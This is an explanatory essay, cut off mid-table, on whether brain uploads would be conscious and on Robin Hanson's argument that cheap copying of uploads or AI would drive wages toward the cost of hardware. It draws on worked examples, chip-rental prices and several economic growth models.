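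Searle agreed that a running computer could logically produce consciousness as a physical effect, as it produces heat, though he thought this scientifically out of the question. In that case, he argued, the hardware, rather than the program, would be the cause. That distinction would matter little to someone about to be uploaded. Searle also wrote that he had not tried to show that only biological systems can think. His argument is therefore stronger against the claim that the right program guarantees a mind than against the possibility of a conscious upload.

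Searle's argument doesn't undermine Hanson's economics. The answers in Searle's examples are indistinguishable from those of a Chinese speaker, so they would satisfy an employer who needed a translator.

### Could the hardware make a difference?

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, ties consciousness to the physical machine using a quantity called Φ (phi). *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains Φ as a measure of how far the whole system influences its parts while the parts keep their distinct functions. A network whose signals never loop back has a Φ of zero.

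In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch use the theory to argue that a detailed brain simulation would not be conscious, just as a simulation of a giant star doesn't bend space-time around the computer. The computer is a physical object with a Φ of its own, but each element in a digital circuit connects directly to only a few others, so they suspect that the machine would break up into many tiny systems, each with very little Φ. Both were co-authors of *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024), which returns to the subject.

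Under the theory, according to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain would be conscious if its physical parts affected one another very much as the parts of a natural brain do. The theory therefore needn't conflict with Chalmers's view of a brain in which each neuron has its own chip. But an upload running on 10,000 to 40,000 ordinary chips would have two to nine million neurons on each chip, and the same circuits would update many neurons in turn.

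Chalmers thinks sharing the work like this makes no difference to consciousness. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does its job, then letting these people take over one another's tasks until only one is left, who keeps written records of every neuron's state. He argues that the system would still have experiences, though the person doing the work wouldn't share them. Tononi and Koch's theory implies that the experiences could disappear along the way, because the physical connections change.

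Critics reply that nobody could test this. Suppose engineers replace a network that contains loops with a larger one that has none but gives the same outputs. By Tononi's theory the first network may be conscious and the second cannot be, yet both would give the same answers when asked what they felt. This is the basis of the "unfolding argument", the subject of a 2019 paper cited in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026). Supporters of the theory accept that behaviour can't settle the matter, since they think consciousness depends on a system's internal structure. They therefore need some other way to show that they are right about machines.

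If they are right, two uploads of the same lawyer, one running on ordinary chips and the other on hardware connected like a brain, could draft identical contracts for identical pay while only the second felt anything. Clients couldn't tell them apart, so a law firm would have no commercial reason to buy the brain-like hardware if it cost more.

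## Why does Hanson expect uploads to lower wages?

Hanson expects uploads to lower wages because employers could add trained workers about as easily as they now install another copy of a program. If copying is cheap and nobody prevents it, some uploads will keep copying themselves until wages fall to the lowest amount any capable upload will accept. He made this argument in 1994, using a contract lawyer as his example, and later extended it to nearly all work.

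Hanson's argument uses little more than supply and demand, but it applies only once an upload costs less to run than a person costs to employ. At October 2026 prices, an hour of an upload's work would cost more than a hundred times the average American hourly wage, even on favourable assumptions.

### Why wages are above subsistence today

The marginal product of labour is the extra output that one more worker adds. Suppose a law firm earns $1 million a year with nine lawyers and $1.1 million with ten. The tenth lawyer's marginal product is worth $100,000, so the firm would pay up to that much to hire them. If many firms compete for lawyers, they bid wages up to about that level.

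If more lawyers enter the market, a firm that already has ten doing its most valuable work might gain only $90,000 from hiring an eleventh. The other ten can't hold out for $100,000 for long, because the firm could replace any of them with someone who would take $90,000. A larger supply therefore lowers the wage of every lawyer, including those whose own work hasn't changed.

An upload's subsistence wage is the income that just pays for its hardware, energy and upkeep. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence whenever population can grow faster than output. In his 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that Malthus's theory has been "a colossal failure for centuries" for biological people, but he thought it would hold once people could copy minds like software.

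Uploads could be produced much faster than human workers. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, an American religious group who averaged nine children per family for a century. If every child survived and a generation took 25 years, their population would double about every 12 years, and each new worker would still need a childhood and an education. An upload whose copies doubled every week would have about a million of them in 20 weeks. Factories and lenders probably couldn't keep up with that, so their capacity would limit the number of workers.

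In his 2012 talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson made a similar point about machines. Factories can make machines quickly, but a worker with a thousand of them isn't much more productive than a worker with five hundred. A shortage of people to use the machines limits growth today. Uploads would remove this limit because factories could make workers too.

### The contract lawyer

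In Hanson's example, a lawyer who is already an upload neither wants copies of herself around nor minds having them. If someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees as long as she thinks it would find its life worth living. She would keep her job, her spouse and any unique possessions, such as a painting, while the copy would have to start from scratch.

The copy remembers law school and every contract the original has drafted, so it can look for work on its first day. If lawyers earn much more than the copy needs for some minimum standard of living, it can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. Hanson suggests that the money could come from the original or from an investor who shares the risk.

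A lender might worry that a copy would refuse to pay a debt the original had agreed to. Hanson answers that lenders could turn away any upload if another copy in its family had deliberately defaulted. They could also lend to the whole copy family and let its members decide who pays. The copies would have good reason to keep one another honest, since one default could cut them all off from credit.

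After the first copy finds a job, lawyers' wages have hardly changed, so making a second is almost as attractive. Although the lawyer may dislike the extra competition, one more copy barely lowers her own pay, and if she refuses, another upload can make the copy of itself instead. Copying therefore continues until the wage falls to the lowest income that any capable upload will accept.

Hanson concedes that some uploads, "perhaps even most", would reject this reasoning, but that makes little difference to the result. Ten uploads willing to work for very little could fill every job by making copies of themselves, whereas ten human lawyers with the same attitude could fill only ten jobs and would barely change everyone else's pay. His argument requires only enough willing uploads to prevent a conspiracy to keep wages high.

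This step is the most convincing in the argument because it doesn't depend on what most people want. If one lawyer in 100,000 were good at the job, willing to be uploaded and content with a very low income, a profession of a million would contain ten such people. A survey showing that 99% of lawyers would refuse to be copied would therefore barely weaken Hanson's argument.

Many of the original lawyers would lose their jobs even as the total number of lawyers rose, and a large fraction of the new ones would be copies of the same person. The lawyers who remained would face unusually good competitors, because a copy of a brilliant lawyer needs about the same hardware as a copy of a mediocre one, and employers would have little reason to buy the mediocre one.

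In a passage from his book that Econlib quotes, Hanson concludes that workers would lose most of the extra pay they get for being cleverer or healthier than others, because the most skilled uploads could be as plentiful as any others. Wages would still compensate for the cost of learning a job. Lawyers would no longer cost much more than janitors, so employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

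Hanson also imagined "open source" people, who would let anyone copy them with only a few restrictions. An employer could pay for the hardware and put a copy to work. Other workers could then charge only for being better than this nearly free alternative. If a capable lawyer made such an offer, wages could fall without any lawyer borrowing money or deciding how many copies to make.

### A worked example

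The following numbers are invented, but they show what the argument does and doesn't predict. Suppose the wage for contract lawyers depends on how many there are:

wage = $100,000 × (*N* / 1 million)^(−0.5)

Here *N* is the number of lawyers, whether people or uploads. With a million lawyers, each earns $100,000 a year. Doubling the number of lawyers lowers the wage by 29%. An upload needs $10,000 a year to cover its hardware loan, energy and upkeep, and we assume for now that some capable uploads will work for exactly that amount.

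At first a copy earns $90,000 more than it needs. Copying is still profitable with four million lawyers, when the wage is $50,000. Copying stops at 100 million lawyers, when the wage has fallen by 90% to the $10,000 a copy needs. The total wage bill has risen tenfold, from $100 billion to $1 trillion, because there are 100 times as many lawyers.

If the exponent is −2 instead of −0.5, clients have much less use for additional lawyers. Doubling the number now lowers the wage by 75%. Copying stops at about 3.2 million lawyers, and the total bill falls by about two thirds.

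| Number of lawyers | Wage, exponent −0.5 | Total wage bill | Wage, exponent −2 | Total wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100,000 | $100 billion | $100,000 | $100 billion |
| 2 million | $70,700 | $141 billion | $25,000 | $50 billion |
| 3.16 million | $56,200 | $178 billion | $10,000 | $32 billion |
| 25 million | $20,000 | $500 billion | below an upload's costs | |
| 100 million | $10,000 | $1 trillion | below an upload's costs | |

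The final wage is $10,000 in both cases because the cost of an upload determines what uploads earn, while demand determines how many there are. Showing that demand for legal work is enormous therefore isn't enough to dispute the fall in wages, since that demand would be met by more lawyers at $10,000 each.

An audience member at the 2012 talk asked how wages could fall while the economy grew very fast. Hanson replied that the population would rise much faster than wages fell. For lawyers' total earnings, this holds with an exponent of −0.5 but not with −2. Clients benefit in both cases, and with −2 they get more than three times as many lawyers for about a third of the money.

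Hanson's reason to expect the flatter curve was that employers use more labour in place of other things as it gets cheaper, so he expected low-wage uploads to work with fewer computers and other aids than people do. Cheap lawyers would probably also attract clients who now sign contracts without advice. But the lawyer example covers only one profession and holds everything else constant. If uploads entered every profession at once, incomes and prices would change too, and predicting the result would take a model of the whole economy.

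### How selection lowers the floor

Few capable people today would choose to live at subsistence, so the first uploads might well insist on more. Suppose the least demanding upload lawyer in the example with the flatter curve wants $40,000 a year. Copying would then stop at 6.25 million lawyers, with wages four times what an upload costs to run. Hanson calls this a values limit, as opposed to a subsistence limit.

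Hanson doesn't expect the $40,000 wage to last. If another capable lawyer is uploaded and will accept $20,000, her copies can take any job that pays more than that. The number of lawyers rises to 25 million, and those who insist on $40,000 find no work at that wage. The population changes because she keeps copying herself after the others have stopped, even though nobody has changed their mind about what makes life worth living.

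The same process has always been possible with children, but it is slow and unreliable because children often reject their parents' values. A copy starts with all the values of its original. Hanson therefore thinks that Darwinian selection of values, which he considers too slow to keep up with the modern world, could become powerful again.

Hanson expects investors to speed up the fall in wages. Those lending money for copies would deliberately look for people who are good at their work and need little for themselves, because such people would have the most left over to repay the loan. In his 2012 talk, he imagined firms choosing a few hundred people from a world population of seven billion and making trillions of copies of them.

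Hanson thinks the families of uploads that got the best financial return on everything they spent, including new copies, training and leisure, would grow the most over the long run. An upload that made copies without caring whether they could earn a living would multiply for a while and then run out of money, so selection wouldn't favour a love of poverty or of copying for its own sake. The successful families would give up "frills" but keep whatever rest and comfort made them more productive. For example, a wage too low to keep a lawyer alert could cost her employer more in mistakes than it saved.

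Hanson's claim that the least demanding of the first uploads would take over is stronger than his claim that values would keep evolving afterward. The first claim only requires that capable people already differ in what they will accept, which they plainly do. The second is weaker because all the copies of one person start out alike, so selection among them can change little until they have drifted apart. Hanson thought that members of a million-copy family would try hard to differ from one another, like identical twins, who he said differ more when they live together than when they grow up apart. This is weak evidence for how adults would behave after waking up as one of a million copies.

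The people selected must also be good at the job, not just willing to work for little. An upload that would work for the cost of its electricity won't lower lawyers' wages if it writes bad contracts. Hanson measures wages per unit of work rather than per hour, so an upload that takes twice as long as its rivals must accept half their hourly pay to compete. But the search covers everyone willing to be uploaded, and each profession needs only a few suitable people.

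### What would slow the fall?

Hanson expected wages to fall quickly, but he listed several things that would slow the fall. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, so programmers would face competition sooner than janitors. Large families of copies might also think too much alike to do well in creative trades. He thought this similarity could be an advantage in contract law, where many standardised lawyers could build a reputation together, because a client who had been happy with one copy would know what to expect from the next.

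Jobs also take time to learn. A fast upload could read the training material quickly, but people learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues, and at first most colleagues would be human. An upload that thought five times as fast as its colleagues would spend much of the day waiting for them. Employers would therefore take on uploads gradually, however quickly factories could make them.

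A trade with no trained uploads would be protected from their competition only for a while. If its wages were high enough to repay the cost of training, a copy of an uploaded lawyer could borrow money and learn the trade. If training took three years and the copy needed $10,000 a year to live on, a million copies of the graduate could split the $30,000 cost at three cents each.

This resembles the economics of software, which is expensive to write and almost free to copy. Software firms charge much more than the cost of a copy to recover their development costs, and Hanson expected some copy families to do the same. They would centralise decisions about copying so that no member could flood the market with copies.

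In the worked example, a single family that supplied all the lawyers would make the most money with 25 million copies. Each would earn $20,000, twice what an upload costs, for a total surplus of $250 billion a year. Making more copies would lower everyone's wages enough to shrink that surplus. With an exponent of −2, even a second million lawyers would reduce the total wage bill, so the family would want to keep the profession small.

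Families that restrict copying are a more serious problem for Hanson's prediction than the lack of bodies or the time needed for training, because they could keep wages above subsistence indefinitely. His prediction depends on rival families competing. A second family could offer lawyers at $19,000 and take most of the business, the first could reply with $18,000, and so on towards $10,000. But if only two or three people in the world had been uploaded, their families might easily agree on a price. In the passage from *The Age of Em* that Econlib quotes, Hanson therefore assumes that uploads have not organised to avoid competing with one another.

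### What the argument requires

For uploads to lower wages in the way Hanson describes, five conditions must hold:

1. Skills survive uploading, so that a copy can start work without years of training.
2. Uploads can learn, because they have to follow a client's affairs, adapt to each workplace and retrain for new trades.
3. A copy costs less to make and run than it can earn.
4. Enough uploads compete with one another to stop any family from setting the price.
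5. No law effectively limits copying.

Hanson analysed a competitive market with little regulation because he thinks economists' predictions are most reliable there. He did not claim that governments would leave uploads unregulated, but he thought only "very draconian intervention globally" could stop human wages from falling to the cost of competing machines.

A generic emulation would fail the first condition. This would delay the fall in wages but not necessarily prevent it, because someone could educate the emulation and then copy it. The education might take many years if the emulation ran only a little faster than a person.

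A frozen emulation would have a bigger problem because it fails the second condition. According to djbinder's memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an emulation without lasting changes in its synapses might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. A frozen emulation of a lawyer might spot a badly worded clause, but it couldn't remember last week's meeting with the client. Employers could restart a frozen emulation from the same saved state for each short task, which might lower pay for very repetitive work. But they couldn't train it for another trade, so uploads could not spread from one profession to the next as Hanson expects.

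### How cheap would the hardware have to be?

The third condition is far from being met. By the earlier estimates, an upload would need between 10,000 and 40,000 H100 chips, with a central estimate of 20,000. In mid-October 2026, customers were paying an average of $2.74 an hour to rent each chip, compared with a median advertised price of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the average price paid, 20,000 chips cost $54,800 an hour.

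American private-sector employees earned an average of $38.00 an hour in October 2026, according to The Tribune's *US nonfarm payrolls rise by 165,000 in October* (2026). To match that wage, the upload would have to rent each chip for about a fifth of a cent an hour, so computing would have to become roughly 1,440 times cheaper. If computing prices halved every two years, that would take 21 years.

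The calculation is more favourable for highly paid work and for uploads that run faster than people. At five times human speed, about the fastest that 20,000 chips might run an upload, each hour of work would cost about $11,000.

| Speed of the upload | Price fall needed to match $38 an hour | Price fall needed to match a $200-an-hour professional |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 1,440-fold (21 years) | 270-fold (16 years) |
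| Five times human speed | 290-fold (16 years) | 55-fold (12 years) |

An upload that needed 10,000 chips would reach each of these points two years sooner, and one that needed 40,000 would reach them two years later. The table includes only the hours an upload spends working. If the upload also had to run while it slept and relaxed, each working hour could cost two or three times as much, though employers might avoid most of the extra cost by copying a rested upload and ending each copy after a short task.

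The assumption that prices halve every two years currently looks optimistic for rented chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a 35% increase since January, citing figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so computing may still be getting cheaper even as H100 rents rise. But the rise shows that an upload's subsistence wage would depend on what other customers would pay for the same chips.

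There also aren't enough chips for uploads to affect many wages. djbinder's memo uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026, which together could run about 2,000 uploads. The 100 million upload lawyers in the worked example would need 50,000 times as many chips.

When the cheapest upload first matched a human wage, it would earn just enough to pay for its hardware, so it could compete with people but could not work for much less than they do. After that, wages could fall only as fast as the cost of computing. If that cost halved every two years, a 90% fall would take nearly seven more years. Wages would fall much more suddenly if scanning and neuroscience held uploads back until the hardware was already cheap. Hanson similarly warned in 1994 that delaying uploads might make their arrival more sudden.

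Hanson's own estimate of the hardware needed was much lower. He assumed 10¹⁵ instructions a second, which about 15 H100s could carry out for $41 an hour, close to the average American wage. But he also assumed 10¹⁵ bits of fast memory, which would require about 1,600 H100s and cost around $4,300 an hour. If his figures are right, computing still has to become more than a hundred times cheaper before running an upload costs no more than the average wage.

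Engineers might find a shortcut called distillation, in which they train a smaller neural network to reproduce what an emulation does. The result might be a simulation rather than an emulation, but an employer wouldn't mind if the work was good. djbinder thinks distillation could probably capture the next few seconds of a person's behaviour at a reasonable cost, but doubts that it could capture how someone's thoughts and memories develop over months or years, which a lawyer's job also depends on.

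Employers would also compare uploads with AI. djbinder estimates that the 20,000 chips needed for one upload could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once. If one of those copies could draft a contract, the upload would have to match the AI's price rather than a human lawyer's wage.

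## Do economic models support the fall in wages?

Economic models partly support the fall in wages. Several models describe an economy in which machines can do every job, and in all of them a person's wage can't stay above the cost of a machine that does the same work. The models differ on whether wages then keep falling, level off or end up higher than before, depending on how quickly machines get cheaper and on what else is scarce.

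These models cover the whole economy, unlike the contract lawyer example. Competition from uploads in every profession would lower wages, but the uploads would also increase total output, which might raise wages.

### A ceiling on wages

The core of the argument fits in one equation:

*Y* = *A* · *K*ᵃ · (*H* + *M*)¹⁻ᵃ

*Y* is yearly output and *A* is the general level of technology. *K* is capital such as buildings and tools, *H* is the number of human workers, and *M* is the number of machine workers, which could be uploads or AI. Adding *H* and *M* assumes that a machine worker can replace a person in any job. The exponent *a* is the share of income that goes to capital, roughly a third today.

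Suppose a machine worker costs *p* to buy. Its owner gives up interest at a rate *r* on that money, and the machine loses a fraction *d* of its value each year as it wears out and newer ones get cheaper. It therefore costs (*r* + *d*)*p* a year. If people earn more than that, firms buy machines instead. Each extra machine lowers the marginal product of labour, (1 − *a*)*Y*/(*H* + *M*), and firms keep buying until the yearly wage *w* satisfies

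*w* ≤ (*r* + *d*)*p*

At 5% interest and a 30% yearly loss of value, a $100,000 machine worker limits the human wage to $35,000 a year. If the price halves, the limit falls to $17,500. Energy and upkeep would raise both figures a little.

The ceiling on wages hardly depends on the exact equation, because it only requires that employers can choose between a person and a machine. An upload would still cost far more to run than a person costs to employ, so for now uploads don't limit anyone's pay.

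### Wages that rise and then fall

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) adds ordinary computers to the model, which help workers without replacing them. As long as machine workers are too expensive, better computers make people more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Once machine workers are cheap enough to compete, wages fall as fast as computer prices, which halve every two years in Hanson's example.

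Hanson wanted to explain how machines could have raised wages for two centuries and still lower them later. In a second version of the model, he ranks jobs by how much better people are at them than machines. Machines do the jobs below some border and people do the rest. Each job makes the others more valuable, so people gain from machines in other jobs even as they lose their own. As machines get cheaper, the border moves up and people retreat to the jobs where their advantage over machines is greatest.

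A person's wage is then what a machine earns multiplied by the person's advantage in the border job. If that advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices; otherwise, they could rise forever. Hanson thought an upload with a well-engineered body could do any mental or physical job a person can, which implies a limit.

Hanson calculates that machines could go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years. This assumes that computer prices halve every two years, that output per person grows by an average of 22% a year, and that people's advantage over machines is three times as large in the job at the 75% mark on the line as in the job at the 25% mark.

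Wages fall as fast as computer prices in this model because Hanson assumes that interest rates stay constant. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) drops that assumption in a model inspired by his. Cheap machine workers make buildings and tools more valuable because there are more workers to use them. This raises interest rates and cancels part of the fall in *p*. In the equation above, the wage then varies roughly as *A* · *p*ᵃ. If *a* is a third, halving the price of a machine worker lowers the wage by 21%.

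Technology also raises wages in this version, so they fall only if the rate at which machines get cheaper, multiplied by *a*, is greater than the growth rate of *A*. With Hanson's numbers of 1% technological growth and computer prices that halve every two years, wages would fall by about 10% a year. They would halve in six to seven years, compared with two years in Hanson's own model.

### How fast would the economy grow?

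A shortage of workers limits growth today. If factories could make both workers and machines, an economy could use its output to make more of almost everything that production requires.

Hanson puts numbers on this. He gives labour a weight of 0.25 in production, ordinary computers 0.02 and all other capital 0.5. The human population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%. Halving computer prices every two years amounts to a continuous decline of about 35% a year. Without machine workers, the growth rate is

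(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

and output doubles every 16 years. With machine workers, the weight of labour moves from the slow-growing human population to computers:

(1% + 0.27 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

With values Hanson calls conservative, output in the model doubles every 18 months. If he raises the weights by 20% and adjusts technological growth to match today's economy, the doubling time drops below six months.

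Nearly all of the 45% comes from the falling price of computers. If prices stopped falling, the second formula would give 4.3%, the same growth as before. So in this model, growth speeds up only if factories can make workers and those workers keep getting cheaper.

The price of computing may not keep falling as fast as it has. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) report in *Discussion* that the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. They add that the parallel chips used for AI have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. If prices fall by 8% a year, Hanson's formula gives economic growth of about 14% a year, so the economy would double in five years. That is still far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

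Hanson's other reason to expect fast growth comes from history. He describes long-term growth as a sequence of eras, each with its own steady growth rate, and projects the pattern forward. His median estimate was that the economy would switch around 2025 to doubling every one to two years. That hasn't happened, although he warned that the estimate was very uncertain. There have been too few of these switches to predict the date of the next one.

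In his 2012 talk, Hanson went further and said the economy might double every month or even every week. His growth formula gives a one-month doubling time only if the inputs that factories can make have a combined weight of more than 98%, instead of 77%. Factories would also have to build copies of themselves within weeks. The model can't test whether they could, because it assumes all capital appears instantly.

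The results are even less stable if technology improves with experience. In that version, lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Because the results are so sensitive, the model can show that very fast growth is possible but can't be used to predict the rate.

### Why comparative advantage isn't enough

Comparative advantage is an old reason in economics to think that people will always find work. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it is relatively good at. Machines that were better than people at every job could therefore still leave some jobs to people.

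This guarantees a wage, but not one that people can live on. Suppose an upload costs $2 an hour to run and can draft four contracts or answer ten letters in that time, while a person can draft one contract or answer five letters. The person should answer letters, being half as good as the upload at letters but only a quarter as good at contracts. But an upload can answer a letter for 20 cents, so nobody will pay the person more than $1 an hour.

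*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) finds the same pattern in a model of AGI that can do all work given enough computing power. Restrepo also explains why essential jobs wouldn't be left entirely to people. If machines only drafted contracts and people only answered letters, the number of contracts would keep growing while the number of letters answered stayed fixed. An economy that needed both would soon use machines to answer letters too, and the price of machine work would then set the wage for answering them.

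In Restrepo's model, people earn the most by doing whichever job within their skills would take the most computing power to automate. Their wage converges to the value of that computing power. People in jobs that aren't worth automating earn even less than this, because firms would automate the work if they earned more. As computing power grows, the economy grows with it, and labour's share of income tends to zero.

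Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages don't change once the economy has built enough extra capital for everyone. If their skills differ, total wages for the existing workers must rise. On this view, a large influx of uploads should not permanently lower total human wages.

But unlike immigrants, robots compete with workers' equipment for investment. If robots become a better investment than tractors, investors will fund fewer tractors, and farmers without tractors produce less. In Trammell and Korinek's example, where a third of income goes to capital, wages fall unless the productivity of human workers grows more than half as fast as the efficiency of robots.

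### Could people carry on without the machines?

Restrepo argues that AGI can't push total wages below their old level, though some workers may lose. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things exactly as people did before, they would earn their old wages. A competitive economy arranges production efficiently, so moving these workers out of the AGI economy can't raise total output. They must therefore have been producing at least as much in the AGI economy, and earning at least as much.

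Hanson's model gives the opposite result because it makes different assumptions about what is scarce. In Restrepo's model, only computing power and human skill limit output, so the workers can take everything they need into the zone. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if production also needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete for them with the AGI economy. For example, a farmer couldn't go back to the old way of farming if a data centre outbid them for the land.

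The two models also differ on the price of computing. Hanson lets it fall without limit, while Restrepo assumes that replacing a given worker always takes some fixed minimum of computing power, and that the value of computing power settles above zero. Computing can't get cheaper forever, so Restrepo's assumption may suit the distant future better. But Hanson's fits the decades when computers are still improving quickly, which matter more to people working then.

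Thompson and colleagues doubt that Restrepo's result would reassure today's workers. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has none, but today's workers already benefit from a great deal of partial automation. Their wages could fall far and still be no lower than what people would earn without computers.

Trammell and Korinek think that shortages of land and energy, which people often suggest would prevent explosive growth, are unlikely to matter soon. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income, and people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. With a 5% share for land, full automation would still raise the long-run growth rate more than tenfold.

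Scarce land makes things worse for wages. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh simulate an economy in which 10% of income goes to a fixed resource such as minerals. Machines take over tasks slowly, and some tasks always remain for people. Wages would rise forever without the fixed resource, but with it they peak after about ten years, and after 25 years people earn no more than the machines that could replace them. This is because the resource slows the accumulation of capital, which would otherwise have kept labour scarce.

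Low wages needn't make everyone poor. Caplan reported on Econlib (2011) that he and Hanson agreed that wages would fall to subsistence, but that people would live well above it because they would own land, capital and robots. Readers replied that many people own little or nothing, and that rents might become enormous. A machine's subsistence wage could also be too low to keep a person alive. People who live on their wages would therefore depend on others sharing the gains with them.

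### Work that only people can do

Hanson allows for one way human wages could keep rising. Some customers may want a service because a person provides it. If people spend a constant share of total income on such services, human wages grow as fast as the economy.

In his example, human labour keeps a weight of 0.05 instead of falling to zero, and the economy doubles every 27 months. If labour's share of income dropped from 25% to 5% overnight, wages would fall by 80%. But with growth of about 31% a year, they would return to their old level in a little over five years and then keep rising. A small demand for human service could therefore be very valuable to workers in a fast-growing economy, provided they could get through the first five years.

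The demand would have to come mostly from people who own capital, because uploads earning subsistence wages would have little to spend. Nobody knows how large it would be. Trammell and Korinek suggest that people might prefer humans for childcare, sport, the arts and religious services, and note that people still spend substantial sums on horses and sailboats, though engines have replaced them for most purposes. Korinek and Suh add priests and judges, whose work a society might decide to keep human even if machines could do it. They find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing after full automation becomes possible.

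Restrepo is more sceptical. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a machine matched the best therapists in the world, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. He argues that, with enough computing power, machines could make up for the missing human touch. Thompson and colleagues answer that this can't work in sport, where the human struggle is the point. They seem right about sport, but sport can't employ most of the population. Childcare and therapy could employ far more people, but it is much harder to guess what customers would choose in those fields.

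Two models suggest other problems with relying on human jobs. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) argues that when machines take over some tasks, the economy shifts towards the work people still do. That work produces data, which eventually makes AI better at it, and wages stagnate. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, find that total labour income can shrink near full automation because there are fewer human jobs, even though average pay in the remaining ones holds steady or rises. Figures for average pay would not show this loss.

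People have often found new kinds of work when machines took over their old jobs, and Hanson admits that his model leaves this out. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs usually combine old abilities. Writing prompts for an AI model, for example, is a new occupation, but it involves things like deciding what one wants, reading the result and judging it. A machine that could already do each of these could do the new job as soon as the job existed.

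### The speed of automation

Korinek and Suh's main model divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power they need. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises over time. Automation makes the economy more productive but crowds people into fewer tasks. More capital helps workers because it makes labour scarce again. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment.

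| Scenario | How quickly machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise forever |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year |

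In the baseline AGI scenario, wages fall by about 64% from the model's starting values, then stay flat while the economy's growth reaches 18% a year. They stop falling because a unit of capital always replaces the same amount of labour. In Hanson's model, wages keep falling because each dollar buys more machine workers every year.

Wages can start to fall very late in the process of automation. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, they climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by 85% before machines can do 91%. An economist studying that economy when machines did three quarters of the work would have seen only rising wages.

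*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would now raise average wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that AI lowers wages only if it can replace labour more easily than any existing estimate suggests. Both rely on data from economies in which machines still need people for many tasks. No wage data can show what would happen if machines could do every job, because no country has yet had such machines.

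With working emulations, machines could do every mental task from the start, though not necessarily cheaply. In Restrepo's model, if computing power is the bottleneck, firms automate gradually and total wages rise along the way. If computing power is already plentiful when the technology arrives, workers' pay drops suddenly once machines can do the last task that still required their skills. Uploads in 2026 would fit the first case, because there aren't enough chips to run many of them, while uploads in the 2090s might well fit the second.

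### Does the argument carry over to AI?

The ceiling on wages applies to AI as well as to uploads, because Hanson's equation doesn't depend on where the machine workers come from. His paper treats uploading as only one possible way to create them. Korinek and Suh, Restrepo, and Trammell and Korinek all write about AI.

In some ways the argument is simpler for AI. An upload has to agree to be copied and to accept low pay, which is why Hanson's argument relies on lenders and selection among copy families. An AI model's owner can run another copy without the model's consent. Competition between owners would then push the price of the model's work towards the cost of running it.

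Full substitution is the weaker assumption for AI. A good upload can do whatever mental work its original could, whereas an AI model might do nearly everything and still have gaps. Even small gaps could matter a great deal. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, wages can rise rapidly with output, because capital helps labour a little and there is an enormous amount of it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the years to 2030 on the assumption that workers displaced by AI look for jobs in other occupations, but with full substitution machines could do those jobs too.

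The gaps might be physical. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) points out that seeing, moving and handling objects take machines far more computing power than logic does, although people find them easy. If that computing power stays expensive enough, people could keep the essential physical jobs for a very long time and earn a lasting share of income. An upload would probably have less trouble with physical tasks, since a scan of a plumber's brain would include the parts that control the plumber's hands. But it would still need a body as good as the plumber's that a plumbing firm could afford.

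## What could prevent or offset the fall in wages?

Governments could keep wages above the cost of running an upload, but only by limiting the number of uploads or making each one more expensive to employ. Alternatively, they could let wages fall and replace the lost income with money from taxes or capital. Hanson prefers the second approach. He thinks almost everyone could end up richer, provided they own a share of the growing economy before their pay collapses. Many people now own very little, even in the United States.

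In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), the bioethicist James Hughes takes Hanson to be recommending an unregulated upload economy. Hanson replies that the lightly regulated market was only a starting point for working out how different rules would change the result.

### What each rule would do to wages

The table applies each rule to the earlier contract lawyer example, using the flatter demand curve. A million human lawyers start out earning $100,000 a year each, and an upload costs $10,000 a year to run.

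| Rule | Lawyers' wage | Number of lawyers | Who gets the difference between the wage and an upload's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $10,000 | 100 million | There is no difference |
| Ban on uploading | $100,000 | 1 million | There are no uploads |
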